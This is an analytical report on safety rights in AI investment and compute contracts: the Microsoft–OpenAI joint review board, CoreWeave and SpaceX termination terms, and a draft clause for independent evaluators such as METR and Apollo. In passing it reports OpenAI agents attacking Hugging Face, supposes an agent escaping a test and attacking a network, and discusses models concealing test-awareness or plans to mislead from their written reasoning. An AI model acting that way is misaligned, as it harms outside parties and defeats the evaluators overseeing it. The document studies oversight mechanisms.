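Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported one breach in The New Yorker in April 2026, after more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India in 2022 through its search engine, Bing, without telling them. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance.

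At least one OpenAI director seems to have learned of the breach in India by chance. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which an employee takes Tasha McCauley, then a director, aside as she leaves a meeting and asks whether she knows about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said it "was kind of completely ignored".

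The quoted passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, but appears to concern the same test. The story is also compatible with Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4, because the review could have happened between the Indian test and GPT-4's public launch in March 2023. Even if Microsoft argued that a small test isn't a release, by its own account the companies had also agreed to review models before "downstream deployment", which seems to include a search engine that answers the public's questions.

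In India, Microsoft took the risk even though it was the investor, while OpenAI, the developer, urged caution. Microsoft also had a search engine to improve, and a review would have delayed that work. A joint board can prevent this only if the developer can stop its partner, for instance by withholding the model until the review is finished. That would have been hard for OpenAI even with a clear contractual right, because it relied on Microsoft for money and computing in 2022. Neither account mentions any penalty for Microsoft.

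The other reported breach concerns OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified by video in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no." Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the board as the deployment safety board. It was therefore probably the joint board, although Dupré describes it as internal to OpenAI.

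Murati's reported testimony is about what Altman told her, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 Turbo went without a review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that it did, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman and that Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't settle the question either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

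Microsoft was well placed to notice a missing review, because its representatives on the board would have known whether they had received any paperwork on GPT-4 Turbo by the time OpenAI announced the model. None of these accounts mentions an objection from Microsoft. It may have objected in private, the review may have taken place, or Microsoft may have seen little reason to delay a model it could sell itself.

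A partner's representatives can also be misled. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure had depended on managers keeping the directors informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Microsoft's members of the joint board reviewed documents that OpenAI's staff had helped write, so they would have relied on OpenAI's managers in much the same way.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His testimony assumed that Molo's version of events was true. A business partner would find that principle harder to enforce because it would struggle to prove a loss if the model had done no harm.

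### What remains of the board

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint process to evolve, and it's unclear whether the board still meets. Microsoft also runs its own reviews before deployment. According to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), these included every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models.

In 2023 Microsoft described its own review as a separate step after the joint one. Its staff tested the model inside a product, where they could add safeguards and measure whether these worked. For Bing Chat, the safeguards included filters on the model's answers and a limit on conversation length.

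Such a review can protect Microsoft's customers, but it comes too late to protect everyone else. A filter on Bing Chat doesn't protect people who use the same model through ChatGPT. The joint board met before a model's first release, so a bad result there could in principle have delayed the model everywhere.

Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to sell through any cloud, which makes a board with only Microsoft on it harder to justify. If Microsoft could still hold up a release, it could delay a model that Amazon was waiting to sell. Amazon would question why a competitor had that power, and a competition authority might too.

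### Does a licence include a right to an explanation?

Microsoft's investment also gave it intellectual property rights to OpenAI's software. According to Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI unit, was using those rights to examine the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was both a partner and a competitor of OpenAI in his role at Microsoft.

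OpenAI was less forthcoming that autumn about o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Holmes reports in *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI. That’s Easier Said Than Done* that Suleyman asked OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked during a video call between senior leaders of the two companies. He was annoyed that OpenAI wasn't giving Microsoft documentation on how it had programmed the model to reason this way. Holmes based the account on one person on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it from others.

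In October 2024 The New York Times described what may have been the same call. Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee because he thought OpenAI was handing over new technology too slowly, according to Beebom's *Microsoft AI Chief Apparently Yelled at OpenAI Employees; Cracks Starting to Appear?* OpenAI's staff complained that Microsoft's engineers had downloaded OpenAI software without following protocol.

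The dispute is about what a technology licence includes. At a minimum, a licence gives permission to use the technology. It may also require the owner to deliver working copies, and some licences also require the owner to provide documents or staff time to help the user understand the technology. Without that last requirement, Microsoft could run o1 for its customers and still not know how OpenAI had trained it.

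The terms that applied in 2024 are unpublished, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI was holding back documents it owed or Suleyman wanted more than the contract gave him. It's also not known whether Microsoft eventually got the documentation. The companies announced that their October 2025 agreement gave Microsoft rights to the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, but they could still disagree about how much help OpenAI must give Microsoft in using those methods.

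Suleyman's request seems to have been mainly commercial. He was trying to make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI, and an explanation of o1 would have helped his team build a competing model. OpenAI therefore had an obvious reason to refuse, regardless of the contract's terms.

The same documents could have been useful for safety. A tester who reads o1's written reasoning might find signs that the model has recognised a test or plans to mislead a user. But if the developer has trained the model to keep such signs out of its reasoning, their absence proves little, so the tester needs to know something about the training to decide how far to trust the reasoning.

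Many safety tests don't require this information, though. To find out whether a model gives useful help with making a weapon, a tester can ask the model for that help, preferably using a version with the safeguards turned down. A partner interested only in safety could have asked OpenAI for much less than Suleyman wanted. The partner could also have had an independent expert read the training documents, to keep OpenAI's methods from reaching Microsoft's developers.

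### Commercial access and safety access

Most of the access that partners are known to have obtained was for building and selling products. A cloud company might, for example, send engineers to a developer's office to make a new model run cheaply on its chips. The engineers would work with the model every day and know when it will launch, but they might not know whether it could help someone make a dangerous virus, because nobody had asked them to check. If they found something alarming, their confidentiality terms might stop them from telling anyone outside the two companies.

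The FTC staff's findings mostly describe access of this kind, which staff warned cloud companies might use to develop competing products. Staff also found access to testing processes in at least one partnership, which is more relevant to safety. This could refer to the joint board, since Microsoft and OpenAI's partnership was one of the three studied, but the findings are anonymised, so this is unclear. The companies' evidence ended in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, so the findings can't show how the disagreement over that model ended.

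Microsoft's technical access and large investment also didn't entitle it to an explanation when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the Musk trial that this reason "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely involved. He thought the directors could have told him which incidents they meant. If they had dismissed Altman because of a dangerous model, Microsoft might have found it just as hard to learn the details.

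Microsoft did obtain one right that reportedly weakened a safety commitment. OpenAI's charter contains what insiders called the merge-and-assist clause, a promise that if another careful developer came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI while it was negotiating Microsoft's 2019 investment, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to protect the clause.

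As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. Altman denied that it existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman has said he doesn't remember this. Amodei recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed." That may be too strong, because OpenAI could still have helped another developer without merging with it, and investors often want a say over mergers. Amodei also now runs a rival company. But the provision did let Microsoft stop OpenAI from keeping the "merge" half of its promise.

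A search of published coverage of Anthropic's prospectus found no right for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Nvidia to test Claude for dangerous capabilities or to receive safety results. Amazon and Google could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, according to the UK competition authority's 2024 decisions. They could presumably have asked about a dangerous model in those conversations, but a right to consult does not include a right to run tests, and Anthropic could answer in general terms.

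Anthropic has also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, as thezvi noted in his reading of the prospectus. It made that commitment publicly and voluntarily, so its partners can't rely on it as they could on a contract term.

The search found no safety rights for Anthropic's partners, but this is only weak evidence that they have none. US securities rules let a company redact confidential parts of the contracts it files if they aren't important to investors. Some agreements also stay private for a long time, as Google's side letter on consultation did.

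### What public authorities obtained

California and Delaware, which are not investors in OpenAI, obtained stronger safety terms from the company than any investor is publicly known to have obtained. The table compares their terms with Microsoft's.

| Who holds the right | What it covers | Where it comes from | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI together | Safety review of a model before release | A joint process set up in 2021; no contract published | Microsoft reportedly bypassed it in India; Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI did so with GPT-4 Turbo |
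| Microsoft | Use and inspection of OpenAI's technology | The licence that came with its investment | OpenAI held back documentation on o1; the outcome is unknown |
| Microsoft | Review of OpenAI's flagship models before it sells them | Microsoft's own policy | No public dispute known |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Changes to safety measures, up to halting a release | Commitments to the two states, including the memorandum with California | Kolter testified that the committee requested two delays and met no resistance |
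| State of California | Notice of certain changes to OpenAI's structure or mission; enforcement in court | The same memorandum | No public use known |

The committee can order OpenAI to change its safety procedures, as well as approve or delay a release, Stokel-Walker reported. It could, for example, approve a release on condition that OpenAI first fix a weak safeguard. The committee has no product of its own to launch, so it has less reason than Microsoft to hurry.

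Microsoft had a similar opportunity to bargain because OpenAI also needed its approval for the 2025 restructuring. But Microsoft's published gains were mostly commercial and included no promise that it would receive test results.

Under the states' terms, most of the safety information stays inside OpenAI. The terms give Kolter and the Foundation access to it, but they don't require OpenAI to send the states a model's test results before launch.

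The states therefore depend on the committee to notice a problem, and the public can see little of how the committee works. Ellen Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little. She still considers the settlement better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants, with little real control over the business.

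The British government had no contract with Microsoft or OpenAI but obtained safety information by asking for it. Its request covered nine areas of safety practice, and Microsoft's published reply is the best public account of how the joint board was meant to work. But such a request depends on goodwill. Microsoft could choose what to include, and its section on the joint reviews doesn't mention the test in India.

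In the same reply, Microsoft supported a licensing system that would require developers to get official permission to build and release highly capable models. Under this system, regulators and developers would have reliable ways to exchange information about evaluations so that they could act on it quickly. A licensing law could make that exchange compulsory for every developer, including those whose partners had never asked for a safety right.

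## When can a compute supplier or platform refuse or cut off a model?

A partner with no right to test a model may still control the chips it runs on or the store that sells it. Before signing a contract, a supplier can turn a developer away for almost any lawful reason, but afterwards it can cut the developer off only on grounds the contract allows. In the few contracts that outsiders can read, those grounds mostly protect the supplier from unpaid bills, lawsuits and damage to its own systems, so a supplier could have no right to cut off a model that is very dangerous to the public.

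### The usual grounds

A supplier can temporarily suspend a service or terminate the whole contract. Suspension works better in an emergency because the supplier can do it quickly and reverse it if the alarm proves false.

Cloud contracts commonly let the supplier suspend or terminate service if the customer breaks its acceptable use policy, which bans uses such as spreading malicious software. Illegal use is often a ground too, but it covers fewer safety problems because releasing an untested model may be lawful. A supplier may also reserve the right to suspend a customer who threatens the security of its network.

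A material breach is a violation serious enough to justify ending the deal. The supplier usually has to send a written notice and can terminate only if the customer hasn't fixed the problem within a set number of days. This works well for late payments but badly for open-weight models, because the developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

Some contracts also let one side end the deal if the other gets a new owner (a "change of control"), or for no reason if it gives enough notice.

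CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed a *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI in May 2025 that shows how many of these grounds a large customer can negotiate away. CoreWeave filed the contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with some terms redacted.

| Ground | CoreWeave's rights against OpenAI in the published text |
|---|---|
| Breach of the acceptable use policy | Compensation only, with no right to terminate |
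| Illegal use | Compensation only, unless a legal order or a regulator requires a suspension |
| Security risk | Not listed as a ground for suspension |
| Unpaid bills | May suspend after a warning, and may terminate if OpenAI still doesn't pay |
| Other uncured material breach | May terminate after written notice |
| Change of control at OpenAI | No right to leave |
| Notice without cause | No right to leave |

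### OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave

The contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI bars CoreWeave from suspending OpenAI's service "at any time for any reason", with listed exceptions. CoreWeave may suspend service to obey a court or law-enforcement order or a regulator's binding demand, for outages the two companies have agreed on, and after events beyond its control, such as a natural disaster. A separate term covers unpaid bills.

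OpenAI must still follow the acceptable use policy. But if it breaks the policy or uses the chips illegally, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, a promise that OpenAI will cover the cost if someone else brings a claim against CoreWeave. The contract's general limit on damages doesn't apply to this promise, so OpenAI could face a very large bill, which gives it some reason to be careful. However, CoreWeave can't use the indemnity until harm has occurred.

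CoreWeave would also struggle to tighten the policy during the contract. OpenAI agreed to the version attached to the agreement, so adding a rule against untested models to CoreWeave's website wouldn't automatically bind OpenAI.

Even with a right to cut off a dangerous model, CoreWeave would have trouble recognising one. It supplies the machines and OpenAI runs its own software on them. CoreWeave is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and in most cases it must tell OpenAI first. That data is defined to include any file OpenAI stores on the machines, which presumably covers a model's weights. CoreWeave is allowed to record how much capacity is in use, but not in enough detail to reveal the data. It could therefore see that thousands of chips were in use without knowing whether they were training a model that could help someone design a virus.

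OpenAI must warn CoreWeave in writing if it expects to be unable to pay its bills within the next four months. It must also report, within 72 hours, any security incident affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information. The main agreement doesn't require OpenAI to report a model's dangerous test results. If an OpenAI agent running on CoreWeave's chips attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI would have to tell CoreWeave only if the incident also affected CoreWeave.

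Termination is also slow. Whichever side ends the contract, CoreWeave must normally keep the service running for a transition period and give at least two weeks' notice of the date it will stop. CoreWeave redacted the minimum and maximum lengths of that period. OpenAI needs the time to move its work elsewhere without cutting off its users, but a dangerous model would also keep running during the transition.

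The exception for legal orders is the most useful one for safety. If a regulator with authority over CoreWeave made a legally binding demand, rather than an informal request, CoreWeave could switch off the service without breaching the contract. It would have to tell OpenAI everything it could about the reason and restore the service as soon as possible. If a court had issued the order, CoreWeave would also have to help OpenAI challenge it if OpenAI asked. A government with the right legal powers could therefore stop a model through its supplier, but the supplier couldn't decide to do so itself.

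Meta accepted looser terms from the same company. Their *Master Services Agreement* lets CoreWeave limit or suspend the service "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or to protect its systems, as well as to obey official orders. Breaking the acceptable use policy is a breach of contract. The agreement also bars Meta from putting "injurious" material on the service. CoreWeave could try to argue that a dangerous model is injurious, but that would be a stretch, since the word appears in a list with unlawful material and malicious code.

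If a customer's AI agent escaped from a test and began attacking CoreWeave's network, CoreWeave could suspend Meta at once. To suspend OpenAI, it would have to get OpenAI's agreement, obtain an order or argue that the attack was an event beyond its control. If the agent attacked somebody else's network, the security ground in Meta's contract would probably not apply, because it covers only the systems of CoreWeave and its providers.

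### Can SpaceX take its chips back from Anthropic?

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. xAI would continue to use a separate data centre, Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026).

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, then wrote on X that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity", which sounded like an unusual safety demand. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the formal press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

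The public descriptions of the contract don't include a harm clause. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from SpaceX's prospectus, which states that either party may terminate with 90 days' notice and mentions no safety condition. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing describe the same kind of termination right. The contract may still contain a harm clause, because a prospectus summarises only part of a contract. But Musk may just have been describing this right to terminate with notice, which a company can use for any reason, including a belief that its customer's AI is harming humanity.

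If there is a harm clause, Musk's wording would make a poor trigger. It refers to actions by the AI, so it might not cover a person who used Claude's advice to make a weapon. It also requires the AI to have acted already, which leaves out a model that failed a safety test but hasn't been released. And it sets no threshold for harm to humanity. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that in February Musk accused Anthropic's AI of hating several groups of people and called it "misanthropic and evil". He might have thought this was already enough to meet the clause. By May he had met Anthropic's leaders and reported that nobody had set off his "evil detector".

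The notice terms are clearer, although they took time to emerge. SpaceX's prospectus described payments from Anthropic of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). A week later, Musk wrote that the deal was a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* (2026) put six months of payments at only $7.5 billion.

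The companies signed further agreements and amendments up to October. The total is now up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can cancel one agreement until January 2027 or the other until March 2027. After that, either side can end each agreement with 90 days' written notice.

Ninety days is a long time to wait if a model is causing harm. At the full rate, the service SpaceX would provide during the notice period is worth:

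$3.1 billion a month × 3 months = $9.3 billion

Anthropic could use all of that computing to keep running the model SpaceX objected to.

SpaceX would have to wait even longer if it discovered misuse before the fixed periods end. Suppose it learned on 1 December 2026 that Claude was helping people attack power grids. It could not use its notice rights until January and March. Infobae (2026) estimates that the contracts could then end in late April and late June 2027 at the earliest. Unless the contracts contain a faster way to end them, SpaceX would keep supplying some of the chips for about five months after the discovery and the rest for about seven.

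Reclaiming the chips wouldn't necessarily stop the model even then. Anthropic also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and could move its most important work there during the notice period. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Losing the chips might force Anthropic to limit how much customers could use Claude or delay training its next model, which would hurt the company without making the existing model safer.

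The notice right is more useful as a threat than as a way to stop a model in an emergency. From early 2027, SpaceX could ask for a safety test at any time and give notice if Anthropic refused. Amazon can't do this under its contract, which runs until 2036. SpaceX could also use the threat of notice to ask for a higher price, which is probably more likely.

Carrying out the threat would be expensive for SpaceX too. An unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX would have to find other tenants for a huge number of chips. This may not take long, since its finance chief has said that demand is growing and that new capacity pays for itself in under a year. But if the chips stood idle for two months, SpaceX would give up $6.2 billion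 in payments. A company would accept that loss only if it were very worried about a model or had another use for the chips.

Musk also wrote in May that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". In November an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the contract would not continue beyond mid-2027. According to Infobae, Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Neither side was reported to have given notice.

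### Suppliers with longer contracts

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable except after a serious breach that the other side fails to fix. But the published details mainly concern Anthropic's ability to leave, which is what its investors need to know. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, quotes the Microsoft commitment as non-cancellable "except in the event of Microsoft's uncured material breach". This explains when Anthropic may stop paying, but not when Microsoft may suspend the service.

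Microsoft might have a broad right to suspend Anthropic for breaking an acceptable use policy, or it might have given up that right, as CoreWeave did with OpenAI. The published terms fit both possibilities, but Microsoft would have much more power over safety if it had the right.

Anthropic's equipment leases are less ambiguous. According to CNA, the draft described leases with the chip company Broadcom, with obligations of about $161.2 billion, that neither party can cancel unless there is a default. A lessor with doubts about one of Anthropic's models would therefore need to show a default to cancel, which in an equipment lease usually means something like unpaid rent. As Anthropic moves more of its work onto leased chips, it will rely less on cloud companies that might have the right to switch off a service.

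This makes Anthropic's access to computing more secure, which also helps safety, because developers use computing to watch for misuse and test models as well as to sell them. If a supplier suddenly withdrew half of a developer's chips, managers might be tempted to cut back on monitoring to save capacity. To avoid this, a supplier could require the developer to stop only the dangerous model and leave the rest of the service running.

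### What can a marketplace or app store refuse?

A platform can refuse a model without switching off any computers the developer depends on. It can decline to list the model, list it with restrictions or remove it later. Testing before listing is safest for customers, because no business has yet built a product around the model. Microsoft already reviews OpenAI's flagship models before listing them.

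A platform that owns its catalogue doesn't need a special safety right to decline a new model, unless it has promised to carry everything the developer makes. In that case, it needs an exception for models that fail its review, and that exception should also cover updates. Otherwise the developer could list a model that passed and later replace it with a more capable one under the same name.

If a platform removes a model, the developer will probably lose some, but not all, of the sales it made there. The three big clouds provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If one of them provided a third of that, it accounted for 16% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $2.7 billion a quarter at the third-quarter level. If that cloud removed Claude and half of the affected customers bought it from another cloud or directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion a quarter.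 That is a serious loss, but it is smaller than the $2 billion to $3 billion estimated in earlier examples for a three-month delay to a new model, so Anthropic might still prefer to launch on the remaining platforms.

The damage to a developer's reputation could be worse. A bank that saw a major cloud company remove a model over safety would want to know why, even if it bought the model elsewhere. But a confidentiality clause could stop the platform from publishing the test results, and customers might then assume that the two companies had quarrelled over money.

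An app store has less information about a model than a cloud marketplace does. When Apple or Google reviews a chatbot app, it examines the software that people install on their phones. The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it without submitting a new version of the app. A store could require notice of each major model change, or test the chatbot regularly after approval.

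Such tests could catch a chatbot that readily produces illegal images or encourages self-harm, because a reviewer can see those failures in ordinary conversation. They are less likely to reveal whether the model could help an expert build a weapon, because testing for that takes specialists and usually a version of the model with fewer safeguards. Removing the chatbot from a store also doesn't affect its website or the developer's sales to businesses. Store removal therefore gives a platform more influence over a consumer product's behaviour than over the development of a dangerous model.

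A model's developer also sets conditions on its use. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, a business that builds a product on Claude may use Anthropic's services only in line with its usage policy and its policy on supported countries and regions. CoreWeave, which supplies compute to OpenAI, also has a use policy, but it can't terminate their contract to enforce it. Whether a company can enforce such a policy depends mostly on whether it or its customer can more easily do without the other.

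### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers use AI models from several companies. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, 76 days later.

The trigger was a change of ownership. Cursor had been an independent customer until it was bought by the owner of xAI, a direct competitor, whose chief executive had sued OpenAI. The purchase gave OpenAI a commercial reason to leave, even if it found no fault in Cursor's product.

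A change of ownership is a practical trigger because the sale of a large company is hard to hide and the parties don't need an expert to confirm it. A developer could also use a change-of-control clause for safety, for example to leave a platform whose new owner had a record of removing safeguards or protecting customers' data poorly.

A compute supplier could adapt the idea to the bodies that oversee a developer. Its contract might let it leave if the OpenAI Foundation lost control of OpenAI Group, or if the Safety and Security Committee lost its power to stop a release. Such a change would normally leave written records, so the supplier could detect it without seeing secret test results. But the clause would protect only the committee's formal powers, so it would give the supplier no ground to leave if the committee kept those powers but stopped using them.

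The Cursor case also shows that the supplier of a scarce product can have leverage even over a customer with a much richer parent. SpaceX could buy Cursor, but it couldn't make OpenAI keep supplying it. Losing OpenAI's models need not have ruined Cursor, because its users could switch to others, but programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would have to find another way to use them.

### Could a rival use safety as a pretext?

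A supplier that competes with a developer may have commercial reasons to cut it off. SpaceX could use Anthropic's chips to train Grok, and any cloud company with its own model gains customers if Claude becomes slower or disappears from a marketplace. If the contract let the supplier act on a vague safety concern, the developer could never be sure the concern was genuine.

How tempting the pretext is depends on what other exits the supplier has. Take a supplier that rents out chips for $1 billion a month when a new customer would pay $1.5 billion. If the contract has two years left and no notice clause, finding a safety reason to terminate immediately is worth:

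$0.5 billion × 24 months = $12 billion

If the supplier could leave anyway with 90 days' notice, the pretext would save it only three months of the lower rent, or $1.5 billion. Once its fixed periods end, SpaceX will therefore need a pretext much less than a supplier committed until 2036. A harm clause in the SpaceX contract would mostly help SpaceX leave sooner.

The worry about pretexts probably helps explain why OpenAI wanted CoreWeave to have so few grounds for suspension, although CoreWeave doesn't build rival models. A developer whose whole business depends on compute will resist any clause that lets a supplier cut it off on suspicion. Lenders would too, since they expect the developer to stay in business long enough to repay them.

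Careful drafting can reduce the danger. The contract could list specific events, such as a model breaking out of a test environment and attacking an outside network, instead of using a phrase like "harm humanity". An independent expert could decide whether one of these events had occurred. In an emergency, the supplier could suspend the service before the expert decided, but would have to restore it after, say, five days unless the expert agreed with the suspension. However, the expert would need information from the developer, and a developer that wants its service back will probably present the evidence in the best light. If the developer refused to cooperate, the suspension would have to continue, because otherwise the developer could get its service back by withholding information.

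The parties could also stop the supplier from profiting from a suspension. Until the expert decides, they might bar it from using the idle chips for its own models or renting them to anyone else, and the developer could stop paying. CoreWeave already accepts part of this, because OpenAI generally doesn't have to pay for service it misses during a suspension unless an official order results solely from OpenAI's breach.

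These terms would make any alarm expensive for the supplier, even a justified one. At SpaceX's full rate, five days without payment would cost it about $500 million, so a supplier might decide to do nothing. The contract could instead make the developer pay for the suspension if the expert found that the danger was real. The supplier would then lose money only if it was wrong, but that risk would still make it hesitate when the evidence was uncertain, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

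A narrower remedy would help more. The supplier could have the right to demand that the developer stop running one named model, leaving the developer free to use the chips for anything else. A supplier that competes with the developer would then have less to gain, since it wouldn't get the chips back and the developer's other products would stay on the market. Customers who depend on those products would also suffer less harm. But a supplier in CoreWeave's position can't see which model is running on its machines, so it would have to trust the developer to comply or get someone independent to check.

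Even with this drafting, SpaceX could give 90 days' notice for commercial reasons and tell the public that it was acting for safety. To prevent that, Anthropic would need a longer contract with no right to terminate on notice, and SpaceX would have to agree to it. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

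## What would a clause requiring evaluation access and disclosure have to say?

An investor with enough bargaining power could ask for the safety right that the public contracts lack. This draft assumes an investor that pays a developer in tranches:

1. The clause covers the developer's three most capable models, including any that only its own staff use.
2. An independent evaluator tests each model before staff outside the training team start using it, and again before its release.
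3. The investor picks the evaluator from a list that both sides have agreed. The evaluator owns no shares in either company.
4. The evaluator may use the models with their safeguards switched off, read the developer's own test results and interview staff in private.
5. The evaluator sends its full report to the developer's board. The investor gets a one-page statement confirming that the test took place and indicating whether the model crossed an agreed danger threshold.
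6. The developer may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from anything the evaluator publishes. The evaluator may say that material is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it.
7. The board answers the report in writing within 14 days, and the developer doesn't release the model before then.
8. The developer tells the evaluator and the investor about a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it.
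9. If the developer breaks one of these promises, the investor may hold back its next payment until the developer puts the matter right, and may ask a court to order it to do so.

Each line could be stricter or looser, and the stricter version usually costs the developer time, money or secrecy.

### Which models, and when?

A public release is the easiest trigger for an investor to observe, but it can come too late. OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A clause triggered only by public release would not have covered the unreleased model.

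METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried a broader approach. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR assessed each company as a whole and planned to repeat the exercise at intervals, regardless of product launches. This can catch a dangerous model that stays inside the company for months. But a developer may have many unfinished versions of a model at once, and testing them all would overwhelm both sides. Under the draft, testing therefore starts only when staff outside the training team begin using a version.

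A list of named models is simpler to administer but goes out of date. In November OpenAI agreed to a pilot with Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and its team will stay for four months. If OpenAI finished a more capable model in the fifth month, Apollo would need a new agreement to test it. A clause covering "the three most capable models" avoids this, because it includes a new model as soon as that model outperforms one of the three.

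### Who does the testing?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. By that standard, Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, can't test Claude themselves, even if their contracts allowed it. They would have to rely on another evaluator, and someone would have to pay for its work.

METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. Accenture, the consulting firm, has closer commercial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate models, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. An evaluator that has invested so much in a working relationship may be reluctant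 to risk it. A contract could reduce this problem by having both sides pay the fee into a separate account before the test starts, so that neither can stop the payment after a bad result.

A developer that chooses the evaluator alone can pick a lenient one, and an investor that builds rival models might prefer one that works slowly. An agreed list of evaluators limits both risks, but few organisations are qualified to be on it. One of them, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described talks about stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If such a ban covered whole organisations and not just individual staff, METR would have to choose between the two developers.

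### What may the evaluator see?

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Evaluators can probably test for dangerous capabilities without any of these, though they might need some customer data to investigate misuse.

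OpenAI's terms for Apollo are narrower. Apollo can examine code, training data and unfinished versions of models. It can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI must authorise them. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews. The companies have discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators at work to prevent leaks, which would undermine such interviews. An engineer who thinks managers cut a safety test short is unlikely to say so in front of a colleague who reports to those managers. The draft therefore requires private interviews, and the developer would have to protect its secrets in other ways, such as keeping all its files on its own machines.

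The clause must also let the evaluator use what employees tell it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule guards against publishing an employee's honest mistake, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing statement out of a public report. A deadline for OpenAI to confirm or correct a statement, such as ten days, would stop it from holding up the report by not answering.

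### Who reads the results?

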